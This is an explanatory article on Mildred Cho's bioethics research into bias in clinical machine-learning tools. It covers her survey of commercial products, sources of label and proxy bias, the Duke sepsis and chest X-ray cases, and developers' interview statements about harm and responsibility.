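# Mildred Cho on bias and health equity in clinical machine learning

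## Cho's work on health care AI and her 2021 commentary

Mildred Cho is a bioethicist at Stanford University who studies how people build machine learning software for health care and how that software can harm patients. Hospitals and insurers use such software to predict, for example, which patients will develop an infection or return to the hospital soon after going home. The software learns from records of past care, which has not served every group of patients equally well, so it can carry those inequalities into new decisions. Much of Cho's research concerns the people who could prevent this, especially the data scientists, engineers and managers at the companies that make the software.

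Stanford Medicine's staff directory lists Cho as a research professor of pediatrics and of medicine. The Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics' *Center Leadership* page lists her as the center's associate director of research, with a main interest in the ethical and social issues raised by new technologies, including genetic testing, gene therapy and AI. The center was named after a donor, Laurie J. Girand, in 2026. It both studies and advises companies, and its faculty have worked with the drug maker GSK on the ethics of AI in drug development, according to Stanford University's *Transformative gift advances biomedical ethics* (2026).

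Cho carried out her studies of health care AI with Ariadne Nichol, a social science researcher at Stanford, and Pamela Sankar, who works on medical ethics and health policy at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) acknowledge grants from the US National Institutes of Health and the Greenwall Foundation, a bioethics funder. The Greenwall Foundation's project *Identifying Potential Barriers to and Enablers of Development of Ethical Machine Learning* began from a concern that machine learning brings companies into medicine that may not recognize its ethical pitfalls.

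The group first surveyed the market, and Nichol, Batten and colleagues published the results in 2021 as *A Typology of Existing Machine Learning–Based Predictive Analytic Tools*. The group then used the survey's list of companies to find 40 developers to interview, and Cho later ran design exercises with programmers. The phrase "principles-to-practice gap", which Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, recurs in the wider literature. It refers to the difference between the ethical principles an organization states and the design decisions its staff make every day.

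### Basic terms

Machine learning predictive analytics is software that learns patterns from past patient data to predict outcomes such as illness, readmission or cost. A developer, meaning anyone who helps build the software, chooses a set of past patients, the inputs for each patient, such as age, test results and earlier diagnoses, and a label, which is the recorded outcome to predict. The program finds patterns that connect the inputs to the label, then uses them to score new patients. Someone sets a threshold, and patients who score above it are flagged, which may lead to a nurse's visit or an extra test.

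The label is often a measurable proxy for the quantity that matters. Because spending is easier to measure than illness, a developer may train a model to predict spending and treat the result as a guide to illness. Nichol and colleagues cite a risk tool from Optum that used costs as a proxy for health needs and produced significant bias against Black patients.

Bias, in this setting, is systematic error or unequal treatment that falls more heavily on some groups of patients than on others. Researchers who test models tend to use a narrower definition that they can compute. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), a study of X-ray software, defines bias as a difference in a model's performance for or against a subpopulation. One common measure of performance is the false negative rate, the share of people with a condition whom the model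 fails to flag:

false negative rate = missed cases ÷ all true cases

Suppose that 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients develop sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, with 100 cases in each of two groups. A model flags 90 cases in the first group and 70 in the second. Its false negative rates are 10 percent and 30 percent, so it is three times as likely to miss a patient with sepsis in the second group. The pooled rate of 20 percent hides this difference. Overall accuracy hides even more, because it also counts the 9,800 patients without sepsis. If the model raised no false alarms, it would classify 99.6 percent of patients correctly while missing 40 people who needed treatment.

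A health disparity is an avoidable difference in health or care between social groups. Disparities existed long before predictive software, but a biased tool can widen them. Health equity is the aim that everyone has a fair chance of good health and care. People who share that aim can still disagree about what a fair model would look like. *Fairness and Bias in Biomedical AI/ML* (Martinez-Martin, Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues, 2025), which Cho co-wrote, notes that some seek equal outcomes while others seek only proportionate representation of groups in the data. A developer could achieve proportionate representation and still end up with the false negative rates in the sepsis example. The paper attributes some of the disagreement to training, with quantitative researchers looking for a mathematical adjustment, social scientists looking at power and hierarchy, and bioethicists starting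 from rights. A team that contains all of them may believe it has agreed on fairness when its members mean different things by the word.

### The 2021 survey of commercial products

Cho's group needed to know what companies were selling before it could ask who was responsible for harm. Government payment rules had given hospitals a reason to buy predictions. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, pays a hospital less if too many patients return unexpectedly within 30 days of discharge. It has also moved toward fixed payments for a whole episode of care, so the hospital absorbs the extra cost of an expensive patient. Nichol and colleagues therefore started their search window in April 2015, when reimbursement rules changed, and ended it on February 1, 2019.

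The researchers searched the news and business archive LexisNexis, the academic index Web of Knowledge, and the job site Indeed.com, where they found results that the other two had missed. They also tried the medical index PubMed but dropped it because its entries often didn't include whether a product was in current use. They included only products that made health care predictions, used electronic health records, and aimed mainly to raise quality while cutting costs. At least one identifiable US hospital, health system or other provider also had to have put the product into use. The researchers sorted the products by the predictions that their makers advertised. Two people independently coded half of the products and settled disagreements with the full team, and one person coded the rest.

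From 1,288 articles and other sources, they identified 106 products from 96 companies, eight of which sold more than one. The abstract of the 2023 interview paper by Nichol and colleagues gives 106 as the number of organizations from which the team picked 15 for interviews, but the paper's methods section and the group's 2022 paper both give 96. According to the survey, 106 is the number of products, not companies.

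Of the 96 sellers, 82 were software companies, eight were hospitals or health systems, and six were insurers. Sixty-eight of the software companies specialized in health care. Only 15 sellers, 11 health care software companies and four hospitals or health systems, had a chief executive with a clinical degree. Sixty-two of the 96 had at least one clinician among their senior executives and board members.

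The researchers counted clinicians because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was testing a scheme that would judge a software maker partly on its "culture of quality and organizational excellence" instead of examining each finished product. Nichol and colleagues doubted that such a scheme would suit companies with little experience of clinical care or medical ethics. Their count of degrees only modestly supports this doubt. They acknowledge that clinicians may work on design teams without sitting on the board, and the survey did not test whether companies with clinicians among their leaders made safer or fairer products.

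The advertised predictions fell into five categories:

| Category | Products | Typical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Disease onset and progression | 62 | Who will develop a disease, get worse or die |
| Treatment | 48 | Which treatment will work best, or who is going without care |
| Cost and utilization | 38 | Who will be expensive or use a lot of care |
| Decompensation and adverse events | 34 | Who will deteriorate suddenly or develop sepsis |
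| Admissions and readmissions | 33 | Who will return to the hospital, or how long a stay will last |

The numbers add up to more than 106 because 71 products made more than one kind of prediction. Some products supported clinical care, such as InSight, from a small company called Dascena, which used vital signs from patients' records to warn of sepsis up to four hours ahead, according to the company. Others helped hospitals manage their finances. Conduent, which had more than 10,000 employees and also served casinos and oil companies, sold the Midas Readmission Penalty Forecaster, which estimated how much Medicare would cut a hospital's payments for excess readmissions.

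Nearly half of the products that predicted disease also predicted cost or use of care, as did nearly all of those that promised to find "care gaps", meaning patients who were going without treatment. The marketing did not define a gap or undertreatment. This matters for equity because a hospital cannot check whether a tool overlooks one group's needs without knowing how the tool defines need. If the definition relies on past spending, it has the same weakness as the cost proxy.

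Nichol and colleagues included only products whose makers promised to cut costs, so their survey can't show that health care AI as a whole is about saving money. The more informative result is that 38 of the products predicted cost or utilization directly. Sellers most often named diabetes, cancer and cardiovascular disease, and Medicare was paying for related care through bundled payments. This overlap suggests that payment rules may have influenced which conditions companies chose, but the researchers did not ask companies about their reasons.

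The researchers worked from public marketing material, so they could not tell whether the products worked as advertised or how often hospitals used them. They probably missed tools that hospitals and insurers had built for themselves and never sold. They did not measure bias in any product. The market has also changed since 2019. Martinez-Martin and colleagues describe health care uses of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for decision support and summarizing text. Neither task fits easily into the five categories.

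### The commentary in *Nature Medicine*

Six months after the survey appeared, Cho published *Rising to the challenge of bias in health care AI* (2021) in *Nature Medicine* (volume 27, issue 12, pages 2079 to 2081). This account of the commentary is based only on bibliographic records, which include no abstract. A limited search found no summary of its argument, though one may exist. Its subject is clear from the title, and at three pages its argument can only be short.

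In *Adding ethics to the mix when developing health care AI*, a Stanford Medicine profile, Cho says that AI lacks standards for evaluating data quality and that developers should think about possible harms while they are still designing a tool. She may have made the same points in her 2021 commentary, but the records don't confirm this. They also don't connect the commentary to the research program with Nichol and Sankar, and it isn't among the four papers the Greenwall Foundation lists under its grant. The developer interviews had been over for more than a year by December 2021, so Cho could have drawn on them, but the timing doesn't show that she did.

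The same issue of *Nature Medicine* included *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (pages 2176 to 2182), which found that image-reading models more often misclassified sick patients as healthy when those patients came from under-served groups. Cho may have been responding to this study, since the two articles share a subject and journals often print a short comment beside a research paper. However, neither article's record mentions the other, so the connection is unconfirmed.

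Evidence of the commentary's reception is just as sparse. At least one later article includes it in a reference list, next to the study of cost as a proxy for illness and several works on bias in clinical research, but the list does not show which claim the commentary supported or whether the citing authors agreed with it. Cho's 2025 paper on fairness, written with Nicole Martinez-Martin and colleagues, cites the pair's 2022 article on representation in clinical machine learning but not the 2021 commentary. No published dispute over the commentary came to light, but with so few responses of any kind, this is weak evidence of agreement.

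## How bias gets from patient records into predictions and care

Bias in health care AI, the subject of Cho's commentary, can enter at several points. Some patients are missing from the training data, while others are recorded with the wrong diagnosis or have their health care costs used as a measure of how ill they are. A model that works at one hospital may fail at another, and clinicians may respond to the same score differently for different patients. Researchers have measured some of these problems far better than others.

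### Patients missing from the data

During training, a model is adjusted to reduce its total error across all the patients in the data. A group that makes up 5 percent of the patients usually contributes only a small part of that total, so better predictions for that group lower it only slightly. This does no harm if the disease looks the same in everyone, but if symptoms or typical test values differ between groups, the model will tend to fit the majority better.

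Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, looked at where the data for clinical AI come from. They identified 7,314 clinical AI papers from 2019 and read a random sample of 600, of which 505 named the source of their data. The United States supplied 40.8 percent of the data sets and China 13.7 percent, and no other country supplied more than 7 percent. These figures count data sets, so they do not show how many Black or rural patients the American data included, or whether the models did worse on people from countries that were left out.

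Checking a model's performance by group also requires knowing each patient's group, which is often poorly recorded. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025), a study of about 5.3 million patients, found that patients whose race was recorded late were older, were less healthy, and made more visits than those whose race was recorded from the start. White patients were over-represented among the late entries and Hispanic patients under-represented. Early measurements of disparities that use only the complete records therefore rely on an unusually healthy sample.

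Many researchers do not check for bias. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reviewed 121 studies and found eight that reported performance by subgroup or tried to reduce bias. Another eight acknowledged possible disparities without testing for them, and the other 105 did not mention equity.

### Labels that record unequal diagnosis

Including every group in the right proportion does not solve the problem, because a label records what a clinician diagnosed, which may differ from what the patient had. In an invented example, two groups each contain 100 people with a disease. Doctors test the second group less often, so they record 90 cases in the first group and 60 in the second. A model that matches these records perfectly would miss 10 cases in the first group and 40 in the second.

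| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Cases in the records | 90 | 60 |
| Cases the model flags | 90 | 60 |
| False negative rate, judged by the records | 0% | 0% |
| True false negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The model misses 10 sick people in the first group and 40 in the second. An auditor who compares its output with the records finds that it flagged every recorded case, and reports no bias. If a better model found all 100 cases in each group, the auditor would count the unrecorded cases as false alarms, 10 in the first group and 40 in the second, and might conclude that the model overdiagnoses the second group.

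A real model can reproduce such a gap only if something in its inputs distinguishes the groups. Otherwise it learns a blend of the two recording habits and gives similar patients similar scores. Deleting race from the inputs may not prevent the gap. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

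*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) treats unequal testing as a distinct source of label bias. Patients who are not tested are usually recorded as not having the disease, so their labels can be wrong. Earlier research cited in *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) found that Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American children are less likely than white children to receive radiological tests in emergency care. The gaps are narrower for conditions with standardized protocols.

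Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) cautions that some predictive features in new child sepsis models may reflect clinicians' judgment as well as physiology. For instance, an order for a blood test may show that a doctor was worried. If a doctor underestimates a child's illness and orders nothing, the model may also score the child as low risk.

This does not happen in every model. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, a study of sepsis detection, found no more prediction errors for non-white or Hispanic patients than for others. The researchers acknowledged that their selection of patients and the data behind their definition of sepsis might contain bias. Their test therefore has the same weakness as the audit in the invented example, though perhaps to a much smaller degree.

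### The Duke sepsis model

The Stanford Medicine profile of Cho illustrates label bias with a program that Duke University Hospital built to identify children at risk of sepsis. The profile's writer says that doctors took longer to diagnose sepsis in Latino children, and that the program learned this delay and then took longer to flag those children. The developers' account supports the claim that doctors took longer, but not the claims that the program learned the delay or was slower to flag Latino children.

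Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy podcast, followed the data scientist Mark Sendak and the emergency physician Emily Sterrett, who began the project in 2019. Their team spent a month defining sepsis by vital signs and laboratory results rather than billing data, which were easy to get but often incomplete. After each change, the team checked that the model found sepsis equally well in patients of different races and ethnicities. In late 2022, the Duke researcher Ganga Moorthy told them that doctors took longer, often by an hour or two, to order blood tests for Hispanic children who turned out to have sepsis than for white children. Moorthy suspected that doctors took white children's illnesses more seriously, or that families were waiting for interpreters.

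Sendak realized that the delay could distort when the data label a child as having sepsis. Suppose two equally sick children arrive together, and the Hispanic child gets blood tests two hours after the other. The records will show the Hispanic child developing sepsis two hours later, and a model trained on many such records could learn to raise the alarm later for Hispanic children. Checking whether the model eventually found each recorded case would not reveal this.

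The team spent about two more months testing for the problem. A second Tradeoffs episode (2023) reported that the model predicted sepsis at the same speed for all patients. The profile is therefore wrong to present the model's delay as an established fact, unless Duke has later results that contradict these tests. Sendak's best guess was that Duke had treated too few children with sepsis for the model to learn the doctors' habit. Small numbers would also have made a modest difference in speed hard to detect, so the tests do not completely rule one out.

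Duke does not appear to have published Moorthy's figures or the timing tests in a research paper. Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, describe how Duke staff later used the same model to try out a procedure for assessing equity, but they focus on the procedure. It is also unclear how common the doctors' delay is elsewhere. *Triage Temperature and Timeliness of Sepsis Interventions in a Pediatric Emergency Department*, which analyzed 385 cases, found no significant difference between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients in the time to antibiotics. However, antibiotics come later in care than the blood tests Moorthy studied, and the estimate was imprecise.

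### The dispute over chest X-rays

Biased labels are also central to a dispute over *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, the 2021 study by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and four colleagues. They trained a standard image-recognition network on 707,626 X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Stanford Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, first using each hospital's images separately and then all three sets together.

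One of the network's outputs was "no finding", meaning it had detected no disease. The researchers measured how often it gave this result for patients whose labels listed a disease. They call this the underdiagnosis rate, which corresponds to the false negative rate for disease of any kind.

Only the Boston data included race and type of insurance. In that data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for female patients, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. It was highest for people under 20 who were female, Black or insured by Medicaid. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random noise would have raised both kinds of error, so the model must have been biased toward calling these patients healthy.

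Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, offered another explanation for that pattern. The original study used one cutoff for all patients, but groups differed in age and in how often they were healthy. In the Stanford data, 7 to 9 percent of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14 to 21 percent of women under 40. With one cutoff, differences of this size can produce more misses and fewer false alarms in the healthier group, even if the link between image and disease is the same in both groups.

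They also objected to the labels. Seyyed-Kalantari's team had split each data set at random into training and test images, so any errors in the doctors' diagnoses were in both. As in the invented audit, a model that copied the doctors' bias might show no gap, and a fair model might show one. Software had also extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. In one check against radiologists' own labels, it scored as low as 0.76 for "no finding", where 1 is perfect.

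Bernhardt and colleagues wanted researchers to separate the possible causes because the remedies differ. A developer can correct for a difference in age by reweighting the data or adjusting cutoffs, but if the labels are wrong, experts may have to label the images again. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair.

Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) also criticized the study in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. A confounding factor, such as age, is linked to both group membership and the error rate, so it can make one look like the cause of the other. Seyyed-Kalantari's team replied to both critiques in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Their original paper had already conceded that the labels might contain doctors' bias, and had argued that unequal underdiagnosis disadvantages a group even when a difference in disease rates causes it.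 That argument is sound if the labels are correct, because a missed patient goes without treatment whatever the reason, but it does not answer the objection that the labels may be wrong.

The same difficulty affects research on newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined models that combine images with text. In the Boston X-rays, the underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. This gap is large, but differences in underlying health are most likely to contribute when comparing age groups. The gap also concerns reading images, so it does not measure bias in language models that summarize patients' notes or answer clinicians' questions.

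### Cost as a proxy for illness

A model that uses a proxy can be biased even when the records are accurate. The main evidence comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. They studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, puts the study at 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 Black and 43,539 white.

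The researchers compared patients' risk scores with signs of how sick they were. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

The cause was the label the algorithm predicted, which was health care costs. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient could get the same score as a healthier white patient. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. A developer who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have missed the bias.

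Obermeyer and his co-authors estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the people in the study, so they were overrepresented even among the patients the biased algorithm selected. Checking for proportionate representation, one of the definitions of fairness that Martinez-Martin and colleagues describe, would not have revealed the problem, which the researchers found by comparing patients' needs.

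The company that made the algorithm confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. A poor proxy may therefore be easier to fix than a biased diagnosis, if the records contain a better measure of need. But diagnoses of chronic illness can also be incomplete, so the new target may still understate the needs of patients who rarely see a doctor.

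### Moving a model to a new hospital

A model can lose accuracy when a hospital's patients, equipment or record keeping differ from those in the training data. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, which makes electronic health record software, before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a later test on 38,455 hospitalizations, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so a failure on this scale is hard for them to notice.

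These figures cover all patients together, so they show poor performance but not bias. The X-ray study gives some evidence that group differences can also change between hospitals. Female and younger patients had the highest underdiagnosis rates in the Boston and Stanford data, but men and people over 80 had the highest rates in the NIH data. The NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its institutes are studying, and some of its subgroups were very small, so the reversal may partly be chance. Even so, a hospital cannot safely assume that another hospital's audit applies to its own patients.

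*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* offers a more reassuring recent result from 198,494 records. It measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under three definitions of sepsis, the results were:

| Definition of sepsis | Cases | Black patients | White patients |
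|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 3,881 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The model ranked Black patients at least as accurately as white patients under every definition. But this accuracy was measured within each group, so it does not show whether a shared cutoff would miss more cases in one group than in the other. Among the same patients, more than twice as many counted as cases under the broadest definition as under the narrowest. A hospital's choice of definition can therefore affect how well a model appears to work.

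Few hospitals seem to look for such problems. The researcher Paige Nong interviewed officials at 13 academic medical centers in 2022, and only four said they considered racial bias when developing or vetting algorithms, Tradeoffs reported. The sample was small, and smaller hospitals with no data scientists are probably less able to run these checks.

### How clinicians use the output

Patients can receive unequal care even when a model's error rates are equal across groups. DeCamp and Lindvall (2023), in *Mitigating bias in AI at the point of care*, argue that equity also depends on reducing bias in how clinicians and patients use algorithms, which may be harder than reducing bias in the algorithms. The Children's Hospital Association article shows how much is left to clinicians' judgment. A flagged child might get closer observation, a later discharge, earlier antibiotics, or better communication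 with the hospital team. If doctors order antibiotics for some flagged children and only watch others who are just as sick, no test of the model will show the difference.

Researchers have measured this route much less than labels or proxies. They could study it by adapting the design of *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, which examines admissions at a Boston children's emergency department. The study separates differences in earlier clinical decisions from differences in outcomes among patients with the same score or medication. With AI alerts, comparing outcomes among patients with the same score would show whether clinicians respond to them equally.

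### Unequal errors and harm to health

An unequal error rate harms someone only if the error changes the person's care and the change makes the person's health worse. Most of the evidence does not show that either happened. Seyyed-Kalantari's team tested its models on old X-rays, and no patient's treatment depended on the results. Duke had not yet switched on its sepsis model when Tradeoffs reported on it in 2023, so the model could not yet have delayed anyone's care. The Epic model was in routine use, but the patients it missed did not necessarily go untreated, because doctors may have recognized the sepsis themselves.

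The cost algorithm comes closest to demonstrated harm. Health systems used it to decide which patients got extra help, and the result was unequal care: it left out Black patients who were sicker than white patients it selected. To show that this harmed patients' health, researchers would also need to know how much the extra help benefited patients and what happened to those who missed it.

Sendak and other experts told Tradeoffs that the cost study was one of the few documented examples of AI harming patients. Sendak believes other algorithms are already harming Spanish-speaking families, though he could not name one. The shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that harm is rare. Sendak said that uncovering this kind of bias takes a lot of time and money, and that neither developers nor health systems have much incentive to look for it.

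## How developers' decisions and company pressures let bias through

Sendak's view that developers have little incentive to look for bias is one data scientist's opinion. Cho, Nichol, Sankar and their colleagues asked about harm in interviews with 40 people who built predictive tools for US health care. The team published three papers from these interviews, in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### The interviews

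The researchers recruited interviewees from July 2019 to July 2020. They chose 15 organizations from their product survey whose mix of sizes, types and products resembled the full list. They searched LinkedIn for data scientists, software engineers and managers at each organization, contacted people in the order the search listed them, and found others by referral. Of the 76 people they contacted, 40 agreed to take part. The interviews lasted 49 minutes on average.

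Thirty-two of the 40 worked for software companies, five for a hospital and three for insurers. Sixteen were senior managers, and 14 had an advanced degree in medicine or another health field. Nine of the 15 organizations sold products that predicted cost or use of care.

The interviewers asked about harms, benefits and regulation, but not directly about who was responsible for preventing harm. Developers who discussed responsibility brought it up themselves. Such unprompted comments have an advantage, because direct questions about ethics can draw superficial answers or ones meant to impress the researcher, as den Braven, Nichol and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine learning for precision medicine*. However, a developer who never mentioned responsibility may still have felt responsible.

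### The harms and causes that developers named

As a group, the developers knew about many of the harms that ethicists had described. For individual patients, they mentioned loss of privacy and what Nichol and colleagues call misdirection of care, in which a tool sends help to people who don't need it or away from people who do. For social groups, the main harm they named was bias. One developer cited the study of cost as a proxy for illness. That study appeared in 2019, the year recruitment began, so the developers may have been thinking about bias more than usual. For the health system, they worried that doctors might lose skills or start ignoring alarms, and that hospitals might buy software with money that would have done more good elsewhere.

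Participants traced some of these harms to the technology. Participant 18 found it frightening when a model predicted well but nobody could explain why, and Participant 35 pointed out that such a model could hide racial bias. Others said a model trained on one population might not work on another, or that colleagues from outside health care assumed more data was always better.

Health records made the problem worse because they come in several formats, are stored in separate systems and follow no common standard for what staff must enter. Participant 42 described discovering too late that "you've just overfitted a model to a big pile of garbage". An overfitted model has learned patterns in its training data that do not hold for new patients.

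The developers also blamed the culture of technology companies. "Failing forward" is the industry's idea that mistakes are a normal and acceptable part of innovation. Participant 3 called this tolerance of failure "antithetical to medicine", where "you're not allowed to fail with people". Participant 2 similarly contrasted a patient who dies with a customer whose Uber doesn't arrive. Developers also complained of hype, meaning claims that the software was more advanced than it was or that its adoption was inevitable.

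Developers treated opacity, poor generalization and the need for huge amounts of data as built into machine learning, which is only partly right. Opacity was partly a choice for Participant 16's team, which gave up some performance to make its work transparent enough for colleagues to check. A company that sees opacity as unavoidable has less reason to consider trading performance for transparency.

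### Technical settings with moral consequences

Participant 24 gave the clearest account of how a technical setting can determine what happens to a patient, using the example of a model that helps an insurer decide which claims to pay. The data scientist has to balance recall, the share of valid claims that get paid, against precision, the share of paid claims that are valid. Recall is 100 percent minus the false negative rate.

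Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid. The model scores each claim, and the insurer pays those that score above a threshold. These invented figures compare two thresholds:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims paid | 880 | 830 |
| Valid claims denied | 20 | 70 |
| Invalid claims paid | 60 | 10 |
| Invalid claims denied | 40 | 90 |
| Recall | 97.8% | 92.2% |
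| Precision | 93.6% | 98.8% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, so someone has to choose the threshold by deciding which mistake is worse. The insurer pays 50 more invalid claims with the lower threshold and wrongly denies 50 more patients with the higher one.

Participant 24 said that the people commissioning a model often don't understand precision and recall, which leaves the data scientist to choose the threshold. This developer would "rather that people have their claims paid than denied". But that discretion protects patients only if the developer sympathizes with them, and another data scientist could quietly choose the threshold that saves the insurer money.

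Participant 24 was talking about patients in general, but a single threshold can also produce unequal errors between groups, as in the chest X-ray dispute.

Participant 5 described an earlier decision, the choice of label. This developer said that companies often build models to predict cost because it is an easily understood outcome, and that the resulting predictions can be irrelevant or even harmful. A separate analytics team was building the model, but Participant 5's team advised on its inputs and outcome, and "we did steer them away from cost-based outcomes". Predicting cost was the choice that had gone wrong in the algorithm Obermeyer studied. It is unclear from the interview what the analytics team predicted instead, or whether patients were better off.

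Few developers described taking such action. Several felt that their company or its customers had the final say. Participant 25 wanted to help patients but called it "a fine line to walk every day", because the company sold its products to other businesses. Participant 1 wondered how to keep patients' genetic data away from underwriters, who assess risk for insurers. Participant 20 was resigned to misuse and said "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do".

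### Eight ways of playing down harm or responsibility

In their 2022 paper, Nichol and colleagues divided developers' statements into moral engagement and moral disengagement. Engagement meant recognizing a moral issue or a conflict of interests, accepting responsibility, or connecting that responsibility to personal values. Participant 8, for example, said that if a model wrongly flagged someone for a stressful treatment, its developers would be partly to blame.

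Disengagement covered statements that played down a harm or the speaker's responsibility for it. The term comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used it for the ways people switch off their own moral standards and so behave badly without guilt. Nichol and colleagues borrowed his vocabulary but made no claim about what was happening in developers' minds. They found eight types of statement, four that minimized risk and four that minimized responsibility:

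| Type | What it minimizes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | Risk | Participant 20 thought identity theft could do more damage than exposing most diagnoses |
| Status quo is worse | Risk | Participant 16 found a person's gut decisions "more scary" than a computer's |
| Risks justified by benefits | Risk | Participant 15 knew that machine learning often penalizes minorities but wanted it to help medicine |
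| Not in my AI | Risk | Participant 10 thought bias mattered more for other technologies, such as devices |
| ML doesn't make decisions | Responsibility | Participant 9 compared a model to a cartoon dog that points, leaving the clinician to decide |
| Off-label use | Responsibility | Participant 31 said that harm depends on users' motives and intentions |
| Not my job | Responsibility | Participant 17 was not a health economist and had not tried to optimize for such things |
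| Regulation prevents harms | Responsibility | Participant 26's team raised a concern, then relied on federal law to prevent the harm |

In the 2023 paper, Nichol and colleagues also cite Participant 17 for the concern that models built around cost could be biased and harm vulnerable groups. A developer can evidently know about a danger without treating it as part of the job.

### How many developers accepted responsibility

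By the 2024 paper's rough count, 28 participants (70 percent) made at least one statement showing moral engagement. Most of these statements showed only that the speaker was aware of a moral issue. In a smaller share, the speaker also accepted responsibility, dealt with a conflict of interest or identified something they could do.

In the 2022 paper, Nichol and colleagues had reported a more favorable result. Almost all statements of moral awareness also acknowledged some responsibility, or at least recognized that developers could cause harm. Including that recognition may explain the difference, since a developer can admit that a model might hurt someone without agreeing to prevent it. The paper also draws on James Rest's psychological model, in which a person must notice a moral issue, judge what is right, intend to do it and then act. Most of the interview evidence concerns the first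 step.

The 2022 paper also reported almost no overlap between the developers who made engaged statements and those who made disengaged ones. Yet Participants 20 and 26 appear in the table above and are also quoted in the paper's discussion of engagement. Participant 26, for example, doubted they would stay at the company if its products didn't benefit patients. Two exceptions in 40 interviews are compatible with "almost no overlap", but they make it risky to classify developers as responsible or irresponsible, because the same person may accept responsibility for one problem and deflect it for another.

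The team found no personal or organizational characteristics associated with a better grasp of harms, though it acknowledged that the sample may have been too small to reveal any. It did not design the interviews to measure how common any view is. It also did not test the developers' products, so the interviews can't show whether developers who made disengaged statements built more biased models.

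### When a disengaged statement may be true

Nichol and colleagues classified statements by how the speaker dealt with harm or responsibility, without checking whether the statements were correct, and some may have been. Doctors do treat groups unequally, as the evidence on testing children in emergency care shows, so Participant 16 could have been right about a particular tool. But a model trained on those doctors' decisions may repeat their mistakes, so a developer has to compare the model directly with current practice to know which is worse.

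The argument that the clinician makes the final decision also has support outside software companies. In *Bridging perspectives*, an interview study on putting AI into health care, most AI experts said that clinicians hold final responsibility under existing regulations, and most clinicians thought they should hold it. Participants in a British study, *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, mostly agreed but disagreed about how much responsibility a tool's makers share. One doctor asked how much blame developers should bear when the AI's advice is wrong.

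The argument works better for false alarms than for missed patients, because a doctor can examine a patient and dismiss a false alarm but gets no prompt to look when a model misses someone. Some of the experts in *Bridging perspectives* also said that developers must define when clinicians should use a tool and train them accordingly, and that responsibility may shift back to developers who do this badly.

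Developers who say "not my job" may be describing their role accurately. Harms, Ankeny and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI developers avoid bias in public health applications?* that other people usually decide which patient data to collect and release. A developer may adapt an existing model without knowing how it was built, or have no role once a hospital starts using it. Blaming such a developer for every bias that appears later would be unfair. Even so, developers often control the label, the threshold and the tests they run before release. Participant 5's team influenced the label of a model that another team was building.

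The "not in my AI" view is harder to defend in Participant 10's case. This developer worked on clinical decision support and saw little risk in it, but Epic's sepsis model is also clinical decision support, and it did badly in an outside test. Participant 10 may not have had that evidence at the time. Relying on regulation was also optimistic, since Nichol and colleagues found that developers generally knew little about the laws covering their products.

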